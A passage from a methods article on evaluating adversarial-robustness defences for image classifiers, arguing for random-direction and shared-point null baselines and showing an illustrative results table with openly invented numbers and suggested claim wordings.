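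Image defences face the same problem. If an embedding has 512 numbers, a random step typically changes the margin between two classes by only about 4% (1/√512) as much as a step of the same length straight toward one class. A random control of equal length may therefore leave nearly every prediction unchanged, so beating it shows only that the defence had some effect.

The evaluator can check whether the random control is too weak by comparing its predictions with those of the undefended model. If they are almost identical, the evaluator should also run a harder control. One option is to draw directions from the differences between pairs of clean training embeddings, which vary in ways that the classifier uses. Another is to lengthen the random steps until they reduce clean accuracy as much as the defence does.

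### What current guidance asks for

Current guidance covers clean accuracy fairly well but doesn't include a null baseline. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues requires clean accuracy and, for defences that can refuse to classify an input, a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the defence refuses more inputs.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" comes closest to recommending a null baseline when it suggests removing all the protective components and attacking the remaining model. This is the identity control. If the model still looks robust, something is probably wrong with the attack. The paper also warns readers not to follow its checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

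RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare models on a public leaderboard. It accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying and run no optimisation loop. These rules exclude most diffusion purifiers, which add random noise, and CLIPure-Cos, which takes gradient steps on every input. The rules do not require a simple baseline. The shared-point baseline satisfies all three for any λ below 1, so the leaderboard could easily include it as a reference for each network.

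Bunzel asks for the clean accuracy gap between a robust model and an ordinary one, which depends heavily on the ordinary model chosen. The 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard are on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, 9.5 points less accurate than the median one, and 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary model with the same architecture. The same-architecture comparison comes closest to measuring how much accuracy the defence itself removes. But across all four leaderboard tracks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 matched models, because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Purification avoids this problem because the evaluator can switch it off and test the same model without it.

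Talluri's toolkit includes more than 50 attacks and an automatic check for misleading gradients, but Talluri describes no test that replaces the defence with something trivial. Running the shared-point baseline through the toolkit would also be a useful test of the toolkit itself. One of its warning signs is an average gradient length above 0.1. The pull multiplies gradients by 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.3 an average length of 0.14 could drop to 0.098 and no longer trigger the warning, even though the gradients would be no more reliable.

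The toolkit also combines its results into one security score:

0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified robustness

Talluri doesn't define "accuracy" here, but presumably means clean accuracy. In the worked example, with no certified robustness and every wrong answer counted as a successful attack, the defence scores 0.416 and the baseline 0.392. A classifier that gives every ImageNet picture the same label would score 0.400, more than the baseline, if an attack counts as successful only when it changes the prediction. Bunzel keeps clean and robust accuracy separate, arguing that any single score hides information. This is clearly the better practice for comparisons with a null baseline.

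### A model report

This table extends the worked example with more invented numbers. "All attacks" is the share of images the system classifies correctly under both the oblivious attack and its own adaptive attack. The last two columns give the defence's lead over each row in percentage points.

| System | Clean | Oblivious attack | All attacks | Lead, oblivious | Lead, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
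| Defence | 63% | 41% | 22% | | |
| No defence | 66% | 2% | 2% | 39.0 (35.9 to 42.1) | 20.0 (17.4 to 22.6) |
| Shared point, equal clean cost | 63% | 35% | 3% | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.0) | 19.0 (16.5 to 21.5) |
| Shared point, equal displacement | 65% | 28% | 2% | 13.0 (10.0 to 16.0) | 20.0 (17.4 to 22.6) |
| Random direction, 50 draws | 66% | 5% (3 to 8) | 2% (1 to 2) | 36 (33 to 38) | 20 (20 to 21) |

Brackets show 95% paired intervals, except in the last row, where they show the range over the 50 draws. Next to the table, the evaluator should state the number of images, the anchors and pull strengths tried, the number of settings tried for the defence, the steps and restarts of each attack, and the equivalence margin.

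The claim's wording depends on the defence's lead over the baseline. With a 5-point margin, the model table supports the first claim below for all attacks and the second for the oblivious attack.

| Defence's lead over the baseline | Claim |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is above 5 points | "Under this attack, the defence is more robust than a common pull with the same clean cost, by more than 5 points." |
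| The 95% interval is above zero but includes 5 points | "The defence is more robust than a common pull, but the advantage may be too small to matter." |
| The 90% interval is between −5 and +5 points | "A common pull is equally robust to within 5 points, so most users wouldn't need the extra structure for this attack." |
| The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | "This test was too small to show whether the defence is more robust than a common pull." |
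| The whole 95% interval is below zero | "A common pull with the same clean cost is more robust than the defence." |
| A clear lead under the oblivious attack, with nearly all robustness gone under the adaptive one | "The defence's structure helps against attackers who don't know about it, and we found no useful protection against those who do." |
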